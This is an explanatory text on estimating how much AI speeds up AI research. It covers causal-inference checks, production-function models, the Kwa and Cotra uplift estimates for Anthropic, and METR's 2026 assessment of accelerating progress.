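The largest earlier change may come from one unusual month, such as December, so *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) lets analysts use the average change instead. If the changes before adoption were 3, 1, 1 and 1 points, the average is 1.5, and allowing a change of up to twice that gives a range of 9% to 15%. When the gap was already widening steadily, analysts can assume that this trend would have continued, with a limit on how much its slope could change. If the gap had been growing by exactly 3 points a month, continuing the trend would reduce the first month's estimated effect from 12% to 9%.

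All these versions assume that the period before adoption indicates something about the bias afterwards. This is doubtful when people adopt a tool because they are starting a new project, since the earlier trend may be flat. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that small earlier deviations then give a narrow range that can exclude the true effect. An analyst can instead set a fixed limit on the bias using outside evidence. For example, Demirer and colleagues found a 23% gain in commits among adopters of Docker, a tool without AI. If adopting an AI tool could bias an estimate that much, an estimated 12% gain in commits would not show that the tool helped.

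The period before adoption is also an unreliable baseline if developers put off work because they know the tool is coming. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) derives bounds that allow for this and for different trends at the same time.

### Placebo outcomes and placebo dates

A placebo outcome is something the treatment can't have affected, such as the trainees' earnings in 1975. If a study finds an effect on it, something other than the treatment must differ between the groups. A good placebo outcome responds to the same confounders as the real one. Holiday requests would be a poor choice for a study of pull requests, because a new coding project might change the number of pull requests but not the number of holiday requests.

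A company that blocks its AI tool from one secure repository could use pull requests there as a placebo outcome. Suppose that, compared with non-adopters, adopters' pull requests rise 5% in the secure repository and 12% elsewhere. Adopters may have been busier, in which case about 5 of the 12 points may not come from the tool. But the tool may also have saved them time that they spent on the secure repository, so the 5% isn't necessarily bias.

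Output from before adoption avoids this ambiguity if developers didn't know the tool was coming. Several earlier periods are better than one, because some can be used to match the groups and another as the placebo outcome. Imbens and Xu give the example of a study of lottery winners with six years of earnings from before the win, where placebo tests support the comparison between people who won different amounts.

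In a placebo-date test, researchers pretend that the tool arrived earlier and repeat the analysis using only data from before the real date. A single false date may give an estimate near zero by chance, so it is better to try many. Suppose an analyst tries 40 dates and gets estimates between −9% and +11%, with 12 of them further from zero than 8%. An estimate of 8% for the real date would then be unremarkable. He and colleagues tested a false release date and found a 21% fall in pull requests, a clear warning that their method could produce a large estimate without any effect from the tool.

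A placebo result near zero is reassuring only if it is precise. An estimate of 1% with a margin of error of 10 points can't rule out a bias as large as most effects in this field. Placebo dates also can't detect a reorganization that happened on the same day as the real rollout, because the earlier data doesn't include it.

### The main threats

In the table, "too high" means that the threat makes uplift look larger than it is.

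| Threat | Direction of bias | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People adopt AI when they have more coding to do | Too high | Repeat the analysis for a tool without AI, or use a placebo outcome |
| People adopt AI after an unusually slow month | Too high | Look for a dip in output just before adoption |
| People use AI mainly on difficult or late projects | Too low | Compare projects of similar difficulty |
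| Adopters' output was already growing faster | Too high | Plot the gap before adoption and calculate Rambachan and Roth's bounds |
| Another change arrives with the tool | Either | Add a comparison series, or stagger the start dates |
| Developers put off work until the tool arrives | Too high | Leave out the last weeks before its arrival, or use Fenaroli's bounds |
| The comparison group uses AI that the logs miss | Too low | Survey the group anonymously, or compare adopters with similar developers a year earlier |
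| The comparison group learns from adopters | Too low | Add a comparison group that has no contact with adopters |
| Adopters' extra code takes up shared reviewers' time | Too high | See whether the comparison group waits longer for reviews |
| Early adopters serve as a comparison for later ones | Too low if the effect grows, too high if it fades | Repeat the analysis with imputation |
| AI makes code longer or splits work into more pull requests | Too high | Check the size of pull requests and the number of releases |
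| The study drops adopters who become inactive | Too high | Apply the same activity rule to both groups |
| The people who gain most adopt first | Too high for the company as a whole | Compare the effects on early and late adopters after equal time with the tool |

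## From one researcher's uplift to a laboratory's pace of progress

A laboratory's pace of research depends on computing power and researchers' other work as well as on programming, so even a perfect estimate of how much AI speeds up its programming would not give its research acceleration. Economists relate inputs to output with a formula called a production function. In 2026, two researchers at METR applied production functions to Anthropic. Thomas Kwa estimated researcher uplift from the amount of code its staff merged, while Ajeya Cotra calculated how much uplift the pace of progress would require.

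### When coding is half the job

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour project coding and half reading, planning experiments and discussing results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast and changes nothing else, the project takes 20 + 2.5 = 22.5 hours, so the researcher finishes 1.78 times as many projects. If coding takes no time at all, the project still takes 20 hours, and output only doubles. With a share h of time spent on coding and a coding speedup of g, output rises by a factor of

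$$\frac{1}{(1-h) + h/g}$$

which can never exceed 1/(1 − h). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives an example from the company's own work, where human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code.

The calculation assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. In practice, a researcher who can produce code easily can try more versions of an experiment and get more from the same hours of thought. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily code can replace other work. Demirer and colleagues used it to explain why releases rose much less than commits. It is zero when the proportions are fixed. Below 1, code and other work are complements, so extra code adds little unless other work grows too. Above 1, they are substitutes, and a large amount of code can make up for a shortage of other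 work.

### Labour and experiment compute

A laboratory has a further bottleneck, because researchers need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. A simple production function for algorithmic progress is

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto L^{a}\, C^{1-a}$$

where L is effective labour, C is compute for experiments, and a is between 0 and 1. This form, called Cobb-Douglas, has σ = 1. If compute stays the same, doubling the rate of progress requires 2^(1/a) times as much labour. That is 4 times for a = 0.5 and about 3.5 times for a = 0.55.

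Ryan Greenblatt prefers a value of 0.55 for a in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the rate of progress takes 2.7 times the labour at 0.7 and 10 times at 0.3. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint on faster progress, which suggests a low value of a. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so in that model a is zero and researcher uplift would not speed up progress.

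Effective labour here means serial labour, so an uplift of 4 is worth as much as letting every researcher do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. That is worth more than four times as many researchers, since a larger team does not get proportionally more done per hour. Even within this framework, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that individual gains translate into equal collective gains. People who rely on the same AI models may pursue similar ideas, so each could produce more while collective progress slows.

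The required uplift also depends on whether labour and compute are complements. The table shows how much labour it takes to double the rate of progress with compute fixed, if the two inputs start out equally important (a = 0.5). The last column gives the most that unlimited labour could achieve.

| σ | Labour needed to double the rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3× | no limit |
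| 1 | 4× | no limit |
| 0.8 | 4.6× | 16× |
| 0.6 | 7.5× | 2.8× |
| 0.5 | no amount is enough | 2× |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from four laboratories' data for 2014 to 2024. The two versions of their model gave conflicting results on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Current models still differ on this. Greenblatt thinks the relationship is close to Cobb-Douglas for increases of less than about 30-fold, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements.

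#### Training compute

AI progress comes both from better algorithms and from training models with more compute each year. Researcher uplift does not directly speed up the growth in compute. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. To double the overall pace, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. With a = 0.55, that takes an uplift of about 5.3, instead of the 3.5 that would be enough if all progress came from algorithms.

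Anthropic's published estimate was much higher. In the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, it reported a productivity uplift of about 4 and said that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large. Greenblatt doubts that an uplift of 40 would be necessary. If it were, a would be only about 0.25 in this formula.

#### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Economists represent this with an equation for the efficiency of algorithms, A, given research effort E:

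$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}, \qquad \beta, \lambda > 0$$

Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. As algorithms improve, the same effort yields slower growth, so effort has to keep rising to maintain the pace.

For example, let β = 0.5 and λ = 1, so that effort must rise by 41% every time algorithms become twice as efficient. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency every year can keep doing so if hiring and new chips raise its effort by 41% a year. Suppose AI then doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, which takes an uplift of 4 at a = 0.5. Efficiency now doubles twice a year, so effort has to double every year to maintain the new pace. Hiring and chips still provide only 41% growth, so the uplift must rise from 4 to 8 within a year to make up the difference. If it stays at 4, progress slows down again.

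### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as before. The stated baseline is sometimes 2024 and sometimes 2021–2025, but output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, the period Kwa uses. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It is also an average, so a few people who merge very large amounts of code could raise it well above the typical engineer's gain.

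In July 2026, Kwa asked what researcher uplift this figure implies if a line of code is as useful, and as concise, as it was before AI. The simplest of Kwa's models is Cobb-Douglas, with code and all other work as the two inputs. If AI helps only with code, then

$$U = M^{h}$$

where U is researcher uplift, M is the rise in code output and h is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and h = 0.5, the uplift is 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. The choice matters a lot. At h = 0.7 the uplift is 4.3, and at h = 1/3 it is exactly 2, so if coding took less than a third of researchers' time, this model gives an uplift below 2 even with no fall in the value of a line.

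The elasticity of substitution between code and other work matters surprisingly little. Kwa's more general model lets it vary and assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. The results for h = 0.5 are:

| σ | Implied coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
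| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by moving time to other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which frees many hours. If the two are substitutes, researchers move time into coding, and a modest speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The uplift is similar in both cases, partly by luck, because the effect of σ nearly cancels when M is close to e², or about 7.4.

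With fixed proportions and h = 0.5, code output could at most double, since any more code would be useless without more of the other work. Kwa therefore takes the eightfold rise as evidence against a strict bottleneck. But the inference fails if much of the new code is of little use to research. Some commenters on Kwa's analysis concluded that it is, pointing out that much of it may be for products such as Claude Code. That code can be valuable to the company without making its research faster.

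AI probably speeds up simple coding more than difficult coding, so Kwa also tried a model with low-stakes and high-stakes code. Kwa assumed that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, and that the two kinds of code are complements. If coding time was originally split equally between them, the eightfold rise implies speedups of 22.6 times on low-stakes code and 2.8 times on high-stakes code, which gives an uplift of 2.49. Across the splits Kwa considers plausible, the uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

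#### Is a line still worth a line?

All of these figures fall if AI uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI added about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use it, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 reduces it to a 4.4-fold increase, for which the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

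Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, and newer models did not seem much wordier. Kwa adds that verbosity could still grow if researchers became so fast that they stopped reading the code.

Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, such as code that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Kwa's general model accounts for diminishing returns to extra code, but not for people spending more time on code than is good for their research, perhaps because coding with AI is fun.

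Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. If AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to about 2.7-fold. The uplift is then √2.7, or about 1.6, which is close to the 1.55 that Greenblatt guessed for Anthropic in April 2026. Rush's assumptions are no more extreme than Kwa's, so the eightfold increase is good evidence of some uplift but weak evidence that the uplift exceeds 2.

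An uplift above 2 would not contradict Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. With a = 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 makes algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast. If algorithms account for two thirds of all progress, overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast. Kwa doesn't adjust for algorithms' share of progress and so expects the overall pace to double at an uplift of about 3.5.

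### Working back from a doubled pace

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the calculation in reverse. It begins with the finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. Cotra did not work on that assessment or see the parts that Anthropic redacted. The calculation has three steps:

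1. Training compute accounts for part of all progress. If the overall pace doubles because of better software alone, algorithmic progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3, because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are uncertain.
2. If labour and experiment compute are about equally important, the uplift is the square of that number, or 4 to 9.
3. Ideas have become harder to find during several months of faster progress, so the uplift needed by now is higher, maybe about 10.

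Cotra notes that this is close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say that internal models give them an uplift of about 12.

The exponent a has the most influence on the result. The table repeats the second step with other values.

| Labour's exponent a | Algorithmic progress 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

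Almost any uplift between 3 and 40 is therefore compatible with a doubled pace. The match with the staff reports adds little support, because nobody has measured *a*, and a different plausible value would have given a number far from 12. The reports are also weak evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by about 4, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Staff may also be reporting the speedup on their current tasks, which tends to be larger than researcher uplift.

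The calculation also assumes that the whole speedup comes from AI labour. If the laboratory had 1.5 times as much experiment compute as its earlier trend implied, the middle figure in the table would fall from 6.3 to 4.2. People disagree about whether compute explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

Cotra's estimate of 10 is four times Kwa's central estimate of 2.5. With a = 0.5 and two thirds of progress coming from algorithms, an uplift of 2.5 would raise the overall pace by only about 40%. Kwa's figure covers coding agents in the second quarter, and uplift may have grown quickly as models improved over the summer, but the doubled pace is an average over a year that began in October 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, code output was only 2.5 times the baseline, which implies an uplift of about 1.6 by Kwa's simplest formula and an overall speedup of about 17%. Either AI was already helping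 greatly with work other than coding, something else caused much of the early acceleration, or at least one of the production functions is wrong.

### Which parameters logs can identify

Logs directly record the rise in code output. If a laboratory also has records of how people divided their time before and after AI, it can calculate the coding speedup by dividing the rise in code output by the rise in hours spent coding. The change in coding's share of time then indicates σ between code and other work. If the share has stayed the same, σ is about 1. This estimate of σ assumes that researchers divided their time sensibly, which the laboratory cannot confirm from logs. A laboratory that kept no record of working time before AI also has to guess h.

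A laboratory could measure whether its code has become more verbose by taking samples of old and new code, having a model remove every unnecessary line, and comparing how much is left. Judging the value of the remaining code is harder. Logs can show whether anyone used a piece of code in an experiment, but someone has to interpret the results to tell whether the experiment was useful.

Logs could also help estimate how much the productivity gain from AI grows with a model's capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Whitfill, Cunningham and seven other economists study a feedback loop in which better AI increases research effort, and research effort produces better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if the combined strength of these two links exceeds a threshold. In their calibration, Anthropic would reach that threshold if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8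 raised research productivity by 15%. They have "almost no evidence" on the first link, because existing uplift studies mostly do not report how the gain changes with capability. Comparing output before and after a change of model could provide some of that evidence, if the study also reports both models' scores on a capability index.

The exponent a is much harder to identify. A laboratory's staff, compute and AI quality all tend to rise together, so an analyst can't use its history to separate their effects. Comparing projects within the laboratory introduces selection bias, because managers may give both the best researchers and the most compute to the most promising ideas. Logs of compute use would show a long queue for experiments, but not how much faster progress would be if the queue were shorter. To learn that, the laboratory would have to change some projects' compute budgets for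 reasons unrelated to their prospects, and it would need a way to measure each project's progress.

Estimating β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, requires a record of progress over many years. The laboratory's effort must also have grown faster in some of those years than in others. Otherwise, a slowdown in progress could mean either that ideas had become harder to find or that effort had become less effective. Most companies have detailed logs of AI use for only a year or two, and the AI itself has changed more than anything else in that time.

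## The 2026 assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

Cotra's estimate of researcher uplift starts from the finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. That finding, from an assessment METR published on 5 November 2026, is itself an uncertain estimate.

The pace also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. As Cotra summarizes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

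1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The first condition concerns whether the trend broke, which a series of capability scores can help show. The second concerns the cause of the break, so assessing it requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed over the same months without AI. The word "plausibly" makes the second condition easier to meet, because Anthropic doesn't have to prove that AI was the cause.

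### Eleven weeks of access

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data.

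*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR did get those models' benchmark scores and the dates when most employees could first use them. These dates show progress more accurately than release dates. If two models become available inside a company twelve months apart, but the company releases the first after four months and the second after only one, the releases are nine months apart and progress looks a third faster than it was.

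Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. According to METR, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative and said it aimed to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

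Readers can compare METR's result with public benchmark scores and fit other trend lines to those scores, but they can't recompute most of Anthropic's internal scores, see its training compute or examine METR's reasons for the 80% figure. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

The missing evidence would not necessarily strengthen the case. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. METR saw that evidence and still considered anything from 1.3 to 3 unsurprising, so the evidence can't have been conclusive.

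### What a point on the index means

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to merge results from many benchmarks into one score. In a common version, the chance that model i solves task j is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the task's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Software finds the values that best fit all the results, which puts two models' scores on the same scale even if the models took different tests.

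Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal. Few results link the two sets, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two.

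This comparison makes sense only if a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives temperature as an example of a scale that meets this requirement. Going from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as going from 2°C to 3°C, so we can meaningfully compare rates of warming. We can't be sure that capability points work the same way.

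Suppose a laboratory's score rises from 120 to 135 in one year and from 135 to 165 in the next. If each point above 135 represents half as much improvement as a point below it, the laboratory progressed at the same pace in both years, even though its score rose twice as fast in the second.

METR tested this by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Its estimate then ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The choice of scale matters more than the confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or scale.

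Anthropic's index also mostly measures tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. The threshold refers to overall capabilities, so acceleration limited to tasks that software can grade might not meet it.

### A time series with no clear starting date

METR's comparison is an interrupted time series with a break in October 2025. This design works best with many observations and a change on a known date, but Anthropic produces only a few major models a year, and its researchers came to rely on AI gradually.

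Anthropic's earlier figures show how much the choice of date can matter. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports the company's estimates from the time of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026.

| Assumed break | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier rate is almost the same in both rows. Moving the break to the next Opus model more than doubles the later rate, because the later period is then very short and ends with a large rise. Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about 8 points higher, a gain that had previously taken about six months. A one-point error in either model's score changes the rate over those two months by 6 points a year.

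An analyst who picks the date that gives the largest change is likely to exaggerate the acceleration. A date chosen from outside evidence, such as when researchers began giving agents whole experiments to run, would be safer. But different teams probably did this at different times, so there may be no single correct date. If progress has been speeding up smoothly, any date will divide it into a slower period and a faster one.

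#### A jump or a faster trend

A one-off advance can also look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose a laboratory's score rises 15 points a year, and a single discovery adds another 8. If the break in the trend is placed just before the discovery, the score rises 15.5 points in the six months after the break. That is 31 points a year, or about twice the old rate. Over the two years after the break, the average is 19 points a year, or 1.3 times the old rate.

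A full year of data doesn't remove this problem. If the jump comes halfway through the year, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores rises by 27 points a year, 1.8 times the old rate. Analysts need to see whether later models keep improving faster than the old trend.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. METR concluded more cautiously that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. It also noted that Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

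#### Other developers as a comparison

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The first explanation would matter a lot for the threshold. For example, if Anthropic appears to have gone from 15 to 28.5 points a year but its earlier rate was really 20, its pace rose by a factor of only 1.4. Under the second explanation, Anthropic's own scores may be a better guide to its progress than scores that include companies that target the benchmarks in training.

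The figure of 1.4 includes Anthropic's models along with everyone else's, so it doesn't come from a comparison with a control group. Even a separate trend for the other developers would be a poor control, because they also use AI in their research. Subtracting their acceleration from Anthropic's would remove some of AI's effect.

### Epoch AI's test of eight trend models

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted eight trend models to four measures of AI capability. The simplest was one straight line. Another allowed separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. A third allowed a single break wherever the data favoured one. The remaining five were curves that steadily steepen, including an exponential and one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

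Epoch AI judged each model by how well it predicted data not used to fit it. It fitted the model to the early data, predicted later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Its main test was the average prediction error over the next six months. It then left out individual observations, or short runs of them, to see whether the best model changed.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
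| Epoch Capabilities Index | Acceleration |
| METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time | Acceleration |
| An index of mathematics benchmarks | Acceleration |
| WeirdML V2, a coding test with five attempts and no outside tools | No sign of acceleration |

Across the three measures that accelerated, the separate lines for reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the curves predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The WeirdML result is weak evidence against acceleration because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

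The test supports a change in the trend, but dates it to 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

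The acceleration Epoch AI found shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress, even when AI does much less research than it does now. A similar advance in late 2025 could explain some of Anthropic's acceleration. The earlier acceleration may also have affected METR's baseline, which starts in March 2024, around the same time. If Anthropic's progress sped up then too, METR compared the past year with a period that was already fast, so the recent acceleration would be in addition to the one from reasoning models.

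### Why METR credits AI with most of it

If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. METR calls its 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

Some interviews support a large role for AI. One researcher said that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done, and that staff now test many more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Such accounts can show how AI might help, but they can't be used to estimate its share of the acceleration.

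METR thinks much of the acceleration in late 2025 probably had other causes, but that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. This could resolve part of the conflict with Kwa's figures, which imply that coding agents had only a modest effect on Anthropic's pace in late 2025. It also means AI's average share of the acceleration over the whole year was probably below 80%.

#### Training compute and algorithms

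METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It had internal data on how much compute Anthropic used for different kinds of training, but readers can't check the figures.

A month later, Anthropic's chief science officer gave some supporting information in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were among the best available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute have usually been too high.

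These facts make a sudden, huge increase in training compute less likely. They don't rule out faster growth, since a company could increase its compute ninefold from 10²⁵ operations and stay below the limit. Kaplan's account also covers years before AI contributed much to research, so the importance of algorithms doesn't show that AI discovered them.

Kaplan also published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Using the loss avoids the problem of choosing benchmarks, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that Epoch AI associates with the acceleration of 2024. The pace of Anthropic's progress on useful tasks could therefore double without a similar change in the loss.

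#### The case for research compute

Besides training compute, a laboratory needs compute to run experiments, and Kaplan thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once growth in this research compute is counted.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's production function, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They now have more ideas ready to test, so each additional chip is more useful than before. If the price of compute stays the same, the company should buy K times as much of it, which restores the old balance between labour and compute. Software progress then speeds up by

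$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

On a logarithmic scale, the extra labour contributes 55% of the acceleration and the extra compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, which gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute. The other 20% is unexplained.

The argument also implies that a smaller researcher uplift can explain a given acceleration. For software progress to be 2.5 times as fast, the uplift must be about 5.3 if research compute follows its old trend, but only 2.5 if compute rises in proportion to the uplift.

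The weakest assumption is that Anthropic could get more compute at a constant price. It would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training and serving customers. To allow for this, suppose research compute grows by a factor of Kˣ, where x is 1 if compute keeps up with labour and 0 if it doesn't respond. AI's share of the combined effect is then

$$\frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.45x}$$

| Response of compute (x) | Growth in research compute if K = 2 | AI's share of the combined effect |
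|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 71% |
| 0.3 | 1.23× | 80% |
| 0 | 1× | 100% |

According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds such a slow response hard to believe because AI companies are constantly concerned with where to use compute.

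Assuming that labour's exponent is higher than 0.55 would also raise AI's share, but Tadepalli doubts this assumption too. Epoch AI estimates that laboratories spend less on staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55.

Tadepalli's calculation shows what a well-run laboratory would do, and Anthropic may not have done it. To find out, we would need to know how much its research compute grew beyond the earlier trend, and METR's statement about training compute doesn't establish that. METR also found no significant bottleneck in experiment compute for the next twelve months, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to keep adding more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates compute. Settling the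 dispute would require a longer record, because a snapshot can't show when or why research compute grew.

### Does compute bought because of AI count?

Tadepalli and METR may disagree more about how to count the effect of research compute than about what happened. Barlark reports that Tadepalli considers a charitable reading of METR's 80%, in which METR credited AI with the effect of research compute that became useful only because of AI. Both accounts could then be correct. If METR instead counted all research compute among the other causes, compute could explain at most the remaining 20%, and the accounts would conflict.

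Suppose AI doubles researchers' labour and Anthropic responds by doubling its research compute. With Tadepalli's formula, there are four possible situations.

| Researcher uplift | Research compute | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | Old trend | 1 |
| 2× | Old trend | 1.46 |
| None | 2× | 1.37 |
| 2× | 2× | 2 |

If Anthropic would not have bought the extra compute without AI, the counterfactual is the first row. Removing AI would also have removed the purchase, so AI caused the pace to double, which statisticians call the total effect. The second row gives the direct effect of 1.46, which is what AI would have done if compute had stayed on its old trend.

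The total effect is the better quantity to estimate for a threshold meant to warn that AI is speeding up its own development. The extra compute is part of that process if a better model leads a laboratory to run more experiments, which then produce a still better model. The direct effect is more useful to a government considering a cap on research compute. In this example, the same AI would speed up software progress by 46% instead of 100% if compute were held to its old trend. Tadepalli therefore sees the argument as support for rules that limit research compute.

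Anthropic might have bought some of the extra compute even without AI, for example because it had raised more money. Suppose funding alone would have raised research compute to 1.4 times its old trend. Software progress without AI would then have been 1.16 times as fast as before, and AI's total effect would be 2/1.16, or about 1.7. An analyst therefore needs to know which compute purchases AI caused, and can't infer this from the total amount of compute.

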